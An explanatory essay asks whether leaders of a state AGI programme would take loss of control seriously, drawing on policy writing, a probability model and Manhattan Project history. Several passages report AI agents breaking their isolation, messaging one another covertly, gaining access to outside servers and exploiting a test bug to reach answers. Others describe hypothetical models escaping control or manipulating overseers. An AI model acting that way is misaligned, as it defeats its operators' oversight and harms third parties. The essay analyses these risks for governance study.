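# Would a government AI programme be run by people who take AGI safety seriously?

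## What a government AI programme is, and what taking AGI safety seriously means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies do most of the work towards it, while governments buy and test AI and sometimes give the companies orders. A government AI programme is any effort in which a state builds, owns or directs the development of advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). If a large state took that advice, a few appointees would decide how fast to work and which risks to take. The question is whether they would worry about losing control of the AI, and whether that would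 depend on what they believed before they took the job. Nobody has run such a project, so the evidence has to come from older state science programmes and from what governments are doing with AI now.

AGI safety is the effort to keep such systems from acting against their operators' intentions or escaping human control. The worry arises because developers train modern AI by rewarding success on a vast number of tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The resulting system does whatever earned the reward, which may differ from what its developers intended. This difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that plans well over long periods could find methods its developers never considered, including ways to evade the people monitoring it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this could happen before training has finished. A powerful enough model might copy its own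 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside machines, manipulate its overseers, or speed up AI research beyond the point where people can follow it.

An incident in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the worry. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it puts on public products. It meant its agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps, to work separately and without internet access. The agents got round both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal service built for something else, and ended up running code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. None of OpenAI's models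 had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. No person had ordered the attack, and it went ahead even though one agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning.

This was a long way from AGI, and the loss of control was temporary. OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert on 19 July and began stopping the runs. Outsiders have checked only part of the story, because OpenAI asked the independent research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Still, capable software got past its operators' limits without anyone telling it to, and researchers disagree about whether better training will cure that tendency or greater capability will make it worse. Hastings-Woodhouse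 finds little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to align powerful AI, or make it behave as its operators intend. She quotes the AI company Anthropic, which puts the difficulty anywhere from very easy to impossible. Senior people in the industry share the worry. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

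### Forms of state involvement, and who runs each

Several people might count as "in charge" of a programme. The political head (a president, minister or cabinet secretary) sets the aim and answers for the result. The programme director controls the budget and schedule. The chief scientist decides what to build and how. Safety staff test the system and report what they find, and their power varies the most.

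In a single state-owned project, all of them work for the government. In the American version that Hastings-Woodhouse sketches, a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would approve or refuse decisions such as training a new model. Safety researchers would work within the technical teams, and a separate risk-monitoring group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The state might be able to set up such a project without buying a company. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can direct the distribution of materials and facilities. A government could therefore in principle claim the computing power that private rivals need, though the scope of the Act is disputed. Several allied governments could also own a project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)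 favours joint ownership over a purely national project because other states would see a national project as a threat. The political head would then be a committee of governments, which might find it harder to agree on an order to stop.

In actual programmes, it is less clear who is in charge. The White House (2025) order that created the Genesis Mission, an American effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying it out, lets him choose a political appointee to oversee daily operations, and gives general leadership to the president's science adviser. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, leads the mission within the Department of Energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). At least three people could therefore be considered in charge of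 Genesis, and each one's views on AGI are relevant.

A state can also own part of a company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, after which the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it judged harmful. This description comes from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the bill. Under the plan, the chief executive would still run the company, and the politically appointed directors would influence it mainly by blocking decisions.

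Soft nationalisation is state control of private AI companies through contracts, orders, licences and security rules, without ownership. A government might demand security clearances for key researchers, station officials inside a laboratory, or require a licence for each very large training run. Any one of these is ordinary regulation of the kind that drug makers and defence contractors face. The term applies only when the measures together give the state control over what the company builds and who can use it. The chief executive and chief scientist keep their titles, and safety staff remain company employees, but the officials who grant the licences and sign the contracts gain much of the power. Those officials may come from defence or intelligence and have no background in AI. The phrase also has a second meaning in current American debate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think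 tank, uses "soft" nationalisation for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which is nearly the reverse, since a state can own shares and control very little.

There are reasons to expect control without ownership to be the more common form. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that states have taken authority, for national security purposes, over every technology that shifts the balance of power, whether it began in public or private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites as a precedent the handling of Mythos, an Anthropic model that went to selected partners because it was good at finding security flaws. The essay argues that a company has conceded the main premise of state control once it concedes that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

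Under an ordinary contract or research partnership, the state is a customer. It can specify what it wants or stop paying, but the company's own people decide everything else.

A body that only tests models built by others, or only coordinates the work of several departments, is not a government AI programme. The difference matters for judging leaders, because the head of a testing body may be very worried about AGI and still have no say over any training run. The American Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, appears to be a coordinating body, judging by the description in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Its name is misleading, because "superintelligence" elsewhere means AI far beyond human ability. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",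 and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) starts from the observation that no single actor controls frontier AI (the most advanced systems), and that each actor has a form of power the others lack. On that view, the power to refuse is a better guide to who runs a programme than a job title is.

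### Secrecy, protection, misuse and control

Officials use the word "safety", and increasingly "security", for four different jobs.

Keeping secrets means stopping spies and thieves from getting the designs or the weights. This is one of the better arguments for state involvement, since private companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Protecting workers and the public means preventing accidents and ordinary harm, such as radiation burns in a weapons plant or an AI system giving a patient bad medical advice. Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a working system to do harm. The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has this job. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, explains that the memorandum creating it refers to "the misuse of SI by foreign state and state-sponsored actors",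 as well as by criminals and fraudsters. All three aims treat the system as property to protect or as a tool that may fail or be misused.

AGI safety refers only to the remaining job, keeping control of the system itself. Specialists treat this job separately. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review, discusses misuse and loss of control separately, and defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for assessing loss-of-control risk and for secure infrastructure for running tests.

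The categories are hard to tell apart in government, partly because one measure can serve several of them. A computer network with no outside connection guards against both spying and the model's escape. The word "security" adds to the confusion. Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI "innovation and security" directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official can sincerely say that AI security comes first without ever having thought about controlling the AI itself.

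Suppose an AI laboratory on a military base employs only researchers with clearances, has guards search bags at the gate, and has no outside network connection. To save time, the director lets the model design and run its own experiments, gives it permission to edit the monitoring software, and cancels the tests that would show how it behaves when nobody is checking. Nothing has leaked, and a counter-intelligence inspector would find no fault with the laboratory's security. But if the model began to work against its operators, the director would find out only after it had done damage.

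OpenAI had a milder failure shortly before the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service that the agents were using as a message board. The next day the security team opened an incident. It closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The team had repaired the security fault competently but had not seen that it had a control problem. In late May another group at the company had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed warnings, and CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI is a private company without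 the classified compartments a state project would have. A secret programme would probably put formal barriers between the people who see odd behaviour and the people who need to hear about it, in which case strict secrecy would make control worse.

### Prior concern, acquired concern and four questions

A leader takes AGI safety seriously if evidence that the system may not stay under control could lead them to change the programme's schedule or budget, or to end it. Speeches and stated probabilities are poor evidence of this. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent may fund precautions, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent may conclude that the only answer is to build AGI before the enemy does. A fair practical test is whether a project's leaders do what Hastings-Woodhouse asks, which is to keep measuring how hard alignment is turning out to be and to keep open the option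 of abandoning a fast push for AGI if alignment looks too hard.

Prior concern is worry about a technology's dangers that a leader held before taking charge of the programme. Acquired concern is worry that develops in office, because of evidence, advisers or accidents. The two differ mainly in timing. A leader with prior concern can act on it while the organisation is still being planned, when it is easy to give somebody the power to halt work. Acquired concern has to wait until evidence appears and reaches someone who can act on it, which at OpenAI in 2026 took from late May to 19 July. Acquired concern may hold up better, since a leader who has watched something go wrong can make a stronger case to a sceptical president than one who has read about it. But it requires a warning that people survive, and they might not have time for a second try after losing control of a system much more capable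 than its operators.

Telling the two apart requires records from before the appointment, such as letters, publications or votes. Memoirs are less useful, because people who ran dangerous programmes have good reason to remember having worried all along. No past government programme built a machine that could work against its operators, so historical cases can show only whether people who feared a technology's particular dangers were listened to, and whether that continued. Four questions apply to any programme, old or new.

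1. Who was worried before the programme began? The answer may be nobody, or it may be people who never got near the programme. It also matters what they were worried about, since fear of a rival's weapon is a different thing from fear of one's own.
2. What authority did they have? A worried adviser can write memoranda. An independent safety authority is a person or office that can stop work on safety grounds and does not answer to those responsible for the schedule. Most safety staff fall somewhere between the two, and their formal powers may say little about whether anyone dares to use them.
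3. What happened when safety conflicted with the schedule? Race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions because a rival might finish first, is at its strongest here. A programme that never faced such a conflict tells us little about its leaders, however careful they sounded.
4. Did the concern survive a change of leader? A precaution that rests on one person's conviction can leave with that person. President Biden's 2023 order made companies share the results of safety tests on their largest models with the government, and it lasted until January 2025, when his successor revoked it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board's powers to come from Congress, and a law is harder to undo than an order, though a new leader can still appoint members who never use it.

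## Arguments over who would end up in charge

People who worried about AGI disagreed over how far to trust those in power long before any government thought of building it. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of AGI, set out a case for optimism that he did not accept himself. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. The "elites" in the argument are the world's senior decision-makers in companies and governments.

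The argument has three steps. There will probably be visible signs of AGI before it arrives. If elites see these signs, they will probably take precautions. If they take precautions, they will manage the arrival of AGI well enough.

Muehlhauser thought a sudden leap to AGI looked unlikely, because new ideas in AI usually need years of adjustment before they work, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly. He also saw reasons to expect governments to take precautions. They had taken effective measures against asteroids and put large resources into climate change, and even a selfish leader has reason to avoid AI that nobody controls. He argued that these precautions could be enough, because a leader who knows nothing about AI can still find good experts by crude methods, such as looking for Nobel prize winners, and early AI systems could help solve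 the safety problems of later ones.

Muehlhauser objected to each step. He put the chance that AGI would arrive without visible signals above 10 per cent, thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to fall short. He cites climate change both as a problem that attracts large resources and as one that elites have handled badly. Both descriptions are fair, since a government can spend a great deal and still do too little. The argument also weakens with each step that is only probable. If visible signals have a 90 per cent chance, the most Muehlhauser would allow, and each of the other two steps has an invented chance of 70 per cent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44 per cent.

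The step about signals has held up best. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how the United States might run such a project, Harris and Harris (2025) describe a test of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The testers asked it to recover a piece of text from a sealed software environment, which failed to start because of a bug. Without any prompting, the model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new environment that printed the answer. This was a small forerunner of the Hugging Face attack, and it happened well before anyone had built AGI. But many of the laboratory insiders Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs of deception in a model, and described a strong temptation to apply a superficial fix and carry on. Leaders who are trying to release a product may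 therefore fail to act even on a clear signal.

Muehlhauser thought elites would "probably not" cope. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he collected other people's opinions, which he warned did not represent any particular group. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was optimistic. He expected it to become clear, perhaps years ahead, that AGI was coming, and governments to grow more concerned as it did. He thought people would get practice because each control problem would follow a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. Companies would also have a commercial reason to solve these problems, since a badly controlled system is less useful. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined similarly smooth progress but was pessimistic. In his scenario, some AI would eventually become intelligent enough to escape its restraints, and elites would scramble to slow things down only when it was already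 too late.

Writers disagree about whether controlling weak systems teaches people how to control strong ones. If it does, an official who starts out indifferent to safety can learn on the job. Harris and Harris expect control methods to improve along the way, but warn that some lessons won't carry over to systems far more capable than people. A run of successes could then mislead an official.

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was hopeful for different reasons: people had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and he thought the most powerful people tended to be the most rational. The nuclear record is encouraging, but it is only one case, and nuclear weapons don't try to evade human control, as an AGI might. Rationality may not help much either if leaders use it to beat each other. One reader of Muehlhauser's collection quoted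 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, as saying that the politicians he met were thoughtful and well-meaning but spent 90 per cent of their effort on defeating the other party.

### Whom a national project would employ

"Elites" is a broad category, and specific people would run a government project. The best-known forecast of such a project is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected opinion to shift as it did over Covid in March 2020, when the country went from near-indifference to shutdown within weeks. AI would keep improving in large jumps, and then a frightening event would occur, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into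 the leading laboratories. Scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close, and the government would step in.

Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily rather than be bought by the state, and that their relationship with the government might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers, the same small circle who already did the work, would move to a secure site under a government chain of command. He invoked Robert Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the physicist and the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, but he named no modern counterparts. He suggested that key officials should need Senate confirmation, and he considered the project's competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. He was confident that a government would handle the safety decisions better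 than start-ups, but not that it would handle them well.

His deadline has not passed, so the forecast could still come true. But the reasoning behind it has a gap, because a technology can be vital to national security without the state running its development. Armies depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computing, which governments mostly buy from private industry, keeping only the last steps of weapon-making secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state directs. If AGI turns out to be a general input like electricity, officials could build secret applications on commercial models and leave training to the companies. However, training the largest models takes enormous computing sites that only a few firms can afford. A state could control AI by controlling those sites, much as it can control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium enrichment.

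The most common argument that a state project would take AGI safety seriously is that its staff would bring their concern with them, and Aschenbrenner's picture supports this. Harris and Harris spoke to 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories about the chance of losing control of AI much more capable than people. Their estimates typically ran from 10 to 80 per cent. Researchers with a financial stake in the companies gave much the same answers as those without one, which counts against the suspicion that they feign concern for commercial reasons.

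Twelve people is a small sample. A bigger weakness is that the argument concerns the people who would do the technical work, so it supports a prediction about the chief scientist but gives much weaker grounds for one about the programme director or the minister above them. A state might also recruit managers from the laboratories, who could be less cautious than their staff. One researcher told Harris and Harris that the chief executive of a leading laboratory would be among the worst people to run a government AI project, and most of the others they asked about him broadly agreed. A remote site and constant surveillance would also put off some worried researchers, though Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept both because they regard the work as a calling.

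Another argument for optimism is that security officials prepare for unlikely disasters as part of their job. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 essay by a self-described non-expert on government, rates national security thinkers as more analytical and farsighted than elected politicians, and governments as generally more patient than companies. CRITIC, an American warning system described by Hastings-Woodhouse, offers some evidence for this. It was set up in 1959 to carry urgent warnings to the president and other top officials, and in its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Few technology companies have anything comparable. But those warnings were mostly about foreign adversaries, and officials who have spent their careers watching rivals may see every danger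 as a reason to get ahead of those rivals.

Security officials also differ among themselves. In an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one participant argued that a national project would improve on the present arrangement, partly because security officials are less inclined than Silicon Valley to move fast and break things. Dave Kasten replied that there are at least two types of security official. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* quotes him describing one as the "cautious, measure-twice-cut-once sort" who managed nuclear deterrence for decades. The other, which he described with an obscenity, is the sort who carried out Iran-Contra, the 1980s affair in which officials under President Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, despite a congressional ban on aiding them. Kasten said it wasn't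 clear to him which type would get control of an AGI project. The other participant asked him what usually decides such contests and whether he knew of any historical examples.

How carefully officials act plausibly depends on the setting they work in. The people who ran deterrence worked inside large organisations with fixed procedures, where several people had to agree before anything irreversible happened. Iran-Contra was run by a small group that wanted quick results and hid its work from people who would have objected. An AI project that a government started suddenly, in secret and in fear of a rival would be more like Iran-Contra, even if it employed people who had worked on deterrence.

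The remaining argument for optimism is that a state can do more about dangerous AI than a company can. A company that discovers its models are dangerous can stop, but its competitors will carry on, so its main recourse is to ask the government for help. A national project has ready access to the president, the military and Congress. It could slow its own work, restrain domestic rivals and negotiate with foreign ones. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* includes a plan of this kind, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that time to automate alignment research with AI. The plan depends on the government already being convinced of the danger, so it is not evidence that the government would be convinced.

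Negotiation also needs willing officials, but in April 2025 Harris and Harris found no national security professional who took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on superintelligence. The people they consulted distrusted both countries too much, and thought the technology for verifying an agreement was years away.

### What appointments would favour

Critics of nationalisation argue that governments know less about this risk than the leading companies and care less about it. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside government, doubted that a department could run such a project well from day to day. If one department had to own it, they thought it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation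 but little with the machines that train modern AI. Harris and Harris also heard repeatedly that some laboratories limit what officials learn by passing information to the government only through their policy teams, who select it first.

Lack of knowledge is easier to fix than lack of concern, though. A department can hire experts, and an official who has never heard a good explanation of the control problem may change their mind on hearing one. Harris and Harris report that a former senior intelligence executive suggested giving a project an ombudsman for AI control, with deep technical knowledge and some authority over what the project builds and releases. This would put at least one worried person close to the top, but the ombudsman would report to the project's leaders and so would not be an independent safety authority.

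Race pressure may determine who is chosen to lead the project. A president who sets it up to beat China will want a leader who promises to do that. A candidate who honestly said that the work might need to stop for a year would not fit the role. Even Aschenbrenner, who took loss of control seriously, put building AGI fast first on his list of the leader's tasks, and put preventing a rogue superintelligence after securing the site and managing the automated research.

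The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, described the race between the American and Chinese militaries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer if both went slowly. But if the Americans expect the Chinese to go slowly, they can win by hurrying, and if they expect the Chinese to hurry, they would rather hurry too than lose. Another economist, Robin Hanson, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but didn't explain why.

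Whether a leader faces this dilemma depends on how dangerous they think hurrying is. In an invented example, victory scores 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe that destroys everyone −1, and going slowly carries no risk of catastrophe. If both sides go slowly, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A side that hurries alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. A leader who puts that risk at 10 per cent values hurrying at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and hurries. If they put it at 40 per cent, hurrying is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and they would rather go slowly as long as the rival does. The two choices are worth the same when the risk is 25 per cent.

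If the leader who fears a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe thinks defeat would be just as bad, and scores both at −1, going slowly is an even bet between 1 and −1, worth 0. Hurrying is worth 0.2, so it looks better again. Whether appointing someone who fears losing control would slow a race therefore also depends on how much worse they think losing control is than a rival's victory.

*Elites and AI* also contains a reply to this pessimism. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, compared AI with the atomic bomb. She argued that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the bomb first, but nobody benefits if an AI escapes control and kills everyone, so rivals have a reason to solve the problem together. Her point is right, but it would persuade only leaders who already think a runaway AI is likely enough to plan for.

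Judging by how governments fill other senior posts, appointments would probably also reward loyalty. A president wants a powerful secret programme run by someone who will follow instructions, and a candidate known for warning about the technology may seem likely to resign. But a trusted friend of the president who became worried might get a pause approved when a distinguished outsider could not. Choosing for loyalty would mainly mean that officials probably shared the president's level of concern, whether high or low. Senate confirmation, which Aschenbrenner proposed, would give other politicians a say, though they might use it to demand faster development.

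Secrecy would further limit who could work on the project. Harris and Harris recommend vetting researchers' families and travel, continuously monitoring their communications, and inspecting their personal phones and laptops. They say a large share of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and they want faster clearance and wider use of an existing scheme that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. Such vetting selects on foreign ties and willingness to accept surveillance, not on views about AGI. It could still exclude critics by accident, if people who distrust authority are more likely both to criticise the project and to refuse its terms. Critics outside the project would also know too little about it to make specific objections.

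Private laboratories are not open either. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. A state project could be designed to do better. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal channel for dissent that has to resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for the complainant and protect their anonymity. She would also extend legal protection to whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Current law sets a stricter test of "substantial and specific danger", which a researcher who has noticed something odd in a half-trained model might struggle to meet. These protections would help worried employees reach the project's leaders, but would not affect who was chosen to lead it.

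### One project or several

Some people hope that bringing all Western AGI work under one authority would make these problems easier, since there would be only one set of leaders to persuade and they would have no domestic competitors to fear. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that the effect on safety could go either way. Merging the projects would reduce racing between companies, but regulation could also restrain separate companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. A merger would also remove some useful competition, which gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell products that customers can trust.

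The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause near the end. But China might centralise too, or try harder to steal the models or to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. Even if the lead grew, Forethought thinks that a government which had justified the project as a race against China could find it politically harder to stop. This supports the worry about appointments, because a leader who promised to be fast now and careful later would have to slow down when the project was closest to success and the pressure to continue was greatest.

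The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough it might have more people and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do net harm, mainly because it would give so few people so much power. That conclusion rests partly on an estimate that the risk of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. A reader who thought the risk much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project, provided its leaders were likely to use their power to slow AI development.

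Forethought also argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. The designers of a single project could give it checks and balances, but it would not depend on them for survival the way a company depends on customers, so its leaders could more easily drop them later. The choice of leaders therefore matters more under centralisation, because fewer outsiders could correct a bad choice.

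Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it governs the world in practice. That possibility makes government leadership more attractive, since a private company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or its shareholders. It also makes a coalition of democracies more attractive than one government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought says these considerations would have to be weighed against others. It adds that if a company builds AGI first, its government will probably intervene anyway, in haste. The government would then have little time to find a careful director, and would probably use whoever was already there.

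### A sum with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the arguments about hiring, selection and learning in office combine. Suppose that 20 per cent of the plausible candidates to lead a project are already concerned about AGI safety, and that selection makes each of them half as likely to get the job as a comparable candidate who is not. In a pool of 100, the 20 concerned candidates then count as 10, against 80 others, so the chance that one of them gets the job is 10 in 90, or 11 per cent. If 30 per cent of leaders who arrive without the concern acquire it in office, the chance that the project ends up with a concerned leader rises by about 27 percentage points (30 per cent of the remaining 89), to about 38 per cent.

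Let *p* be the share of candidates who are concerned, *s* the factor by which selection multiplies their odds, and *c* the share of unconcerned appointees who become concerned in office. The chance of appointing a concerned leader is *q* = *sp* / (1 − *p* + *sp*), and the chance of ending up with one is *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Each change in the table below doubles one input and keeps the others fixed.

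| Change | Concerned when appointed | Concerned in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 38% |
| 40% of candidates are concerned, up from 20% | 25% | 48% |
| Selection no longer counts against them | 20% | 44% |
| 60% of the rest become concerned, up from 30% | 11% | 64% |

With these numbers, conversion in office matters most. It accounts for 27 of the original 38 points, and doubling it has a larger effect than doubling the number of concerned candidates or removing the bias against them. This is because most leaders take office without the concern, so anything that changes their minds can affect many of them.

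The ranking changes if the state recruits from a different pool. Suppose it chose its leader from laboratory researchers, and 80 per cent of them were concerned. Even with the same bias in selection, the chance of appointing a concerned leader would be 67 per cent. Conversion would then raise it by only 10 points, to 77 per cent. For a chief scientist, who would probably come from a laboratory, the choice of pool could therefore matter more than anything that happened afterwards. For a minister or a programme director from the defence world, the conversion rate matters most.

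The calculation also treats its inputs as independent, which they probably are not. A president who passes over concerned candidates because they might slow the work is likely to choose people who are hard to convince of the risks, and to give them like-minded advisers. If that cut the conversion rate from 30 per cent to 10, the final figure would fall from 38 per cent to 20, the same as the share of concerned people in the original pool.

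## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state AGI programme and the best-known case of scientists asking whether their own work might end the world. It ran from August 1942 to December 1946 and cost $2 billion during the war, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club, an American veterans' group. Its leaders faced a possible planet-wide accident, radiation, and the arms race that the bomb might start. They handled these risks so differently that no single verdict on whether they "took safety seriously" would be accurate.

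### Who led it, and what they had said

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, ran American war research because he had talked President Roosevelt into creating an agency for it in 1940. His deputy, James Conant, was a chemist and president of Harvard who had worked on poison gas in the First World War. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the scientific committee that backed a bomb programme in 1941, then headed the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors for making plutonium. The army put Leslie Groves in command in September 1942. He had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon, and his superiors wanted somebody who finished large jobs quickly. Groves chose Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had never run anything large, and security officers objected to his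 communist friends, but he understood the whole problem and could explain it to Groves.

None of the five got his job because he worried about the bomb. Before 1942 their recorded fears were mostly about Germany getting one first. Compton warned in his November 1941 review that such weapons might decide military superiority within a few years. Conant had doubted that a bomb would be ready in time to matter. Oppenheimer wrote to a friend in February 1939 that a small block of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell", and he sounds more excited than afraid. Groves had no background in nuclear physics and seems to have recorded no opinion. Bush is a partial exception, because when he briefed Roosevelt in October 1941, they also discussed how to control the bomb after the war.

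Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had the longest record of concern among the physicists. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he saw that it could lead to a weapon. But he feared a German bomb more, so in 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt the letter that helped to start the American programme. Szilard spent the war on the staff of Compton's laboratory, with no authority over the project. In October 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, refused to sign it.

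### Igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, names eight of them, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already interested in using a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. He asked whether a bomb might also set off fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the planet.

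Bethe, the leading authority on fusion in stars, told the story in a 1991 interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and travelled to tell his superior, Compton. Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and thought Teller was soon convinced. Oppenheimer accepted the answer when he came back. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which agrees with Bethe's memory.

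Compton later said that he and Oppenheimer had agreed they needed more experiments to confirm that the atmosphere was safe. He also claimed that they would have accepted a Nazi victory rather than risk ending human life. They never faced that choice, because the theorists gave a reassuring answer and the work could continue while they refined it.

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compares the energy that fusion adds to a patch of hot air with the energy that leaves as radiation. For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of gain is

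½ *N*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The term ⟨*σv*⟩ is an average, over all the collisions at that temperature, of the nuclei's relative speed multiplied by their cross-section, which is the size of target they present to each other. The half avoids counting each collision twice.

Nobody had measured the cross-section, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, however slow the collision. They also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus.

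The loss comes from electrons, which separate from their atoms in air this hot and give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. The air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and can't heat the next patch. The "safety factor" is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, and a reaction can sustain itself only if the factor falls below 1. At lower temperatures the loss is far greater than the gain, but the factor falls as the air gets hotter. The lowest value in the report is about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV. This fall is described in the abstract as the only disquieting feature of the result.

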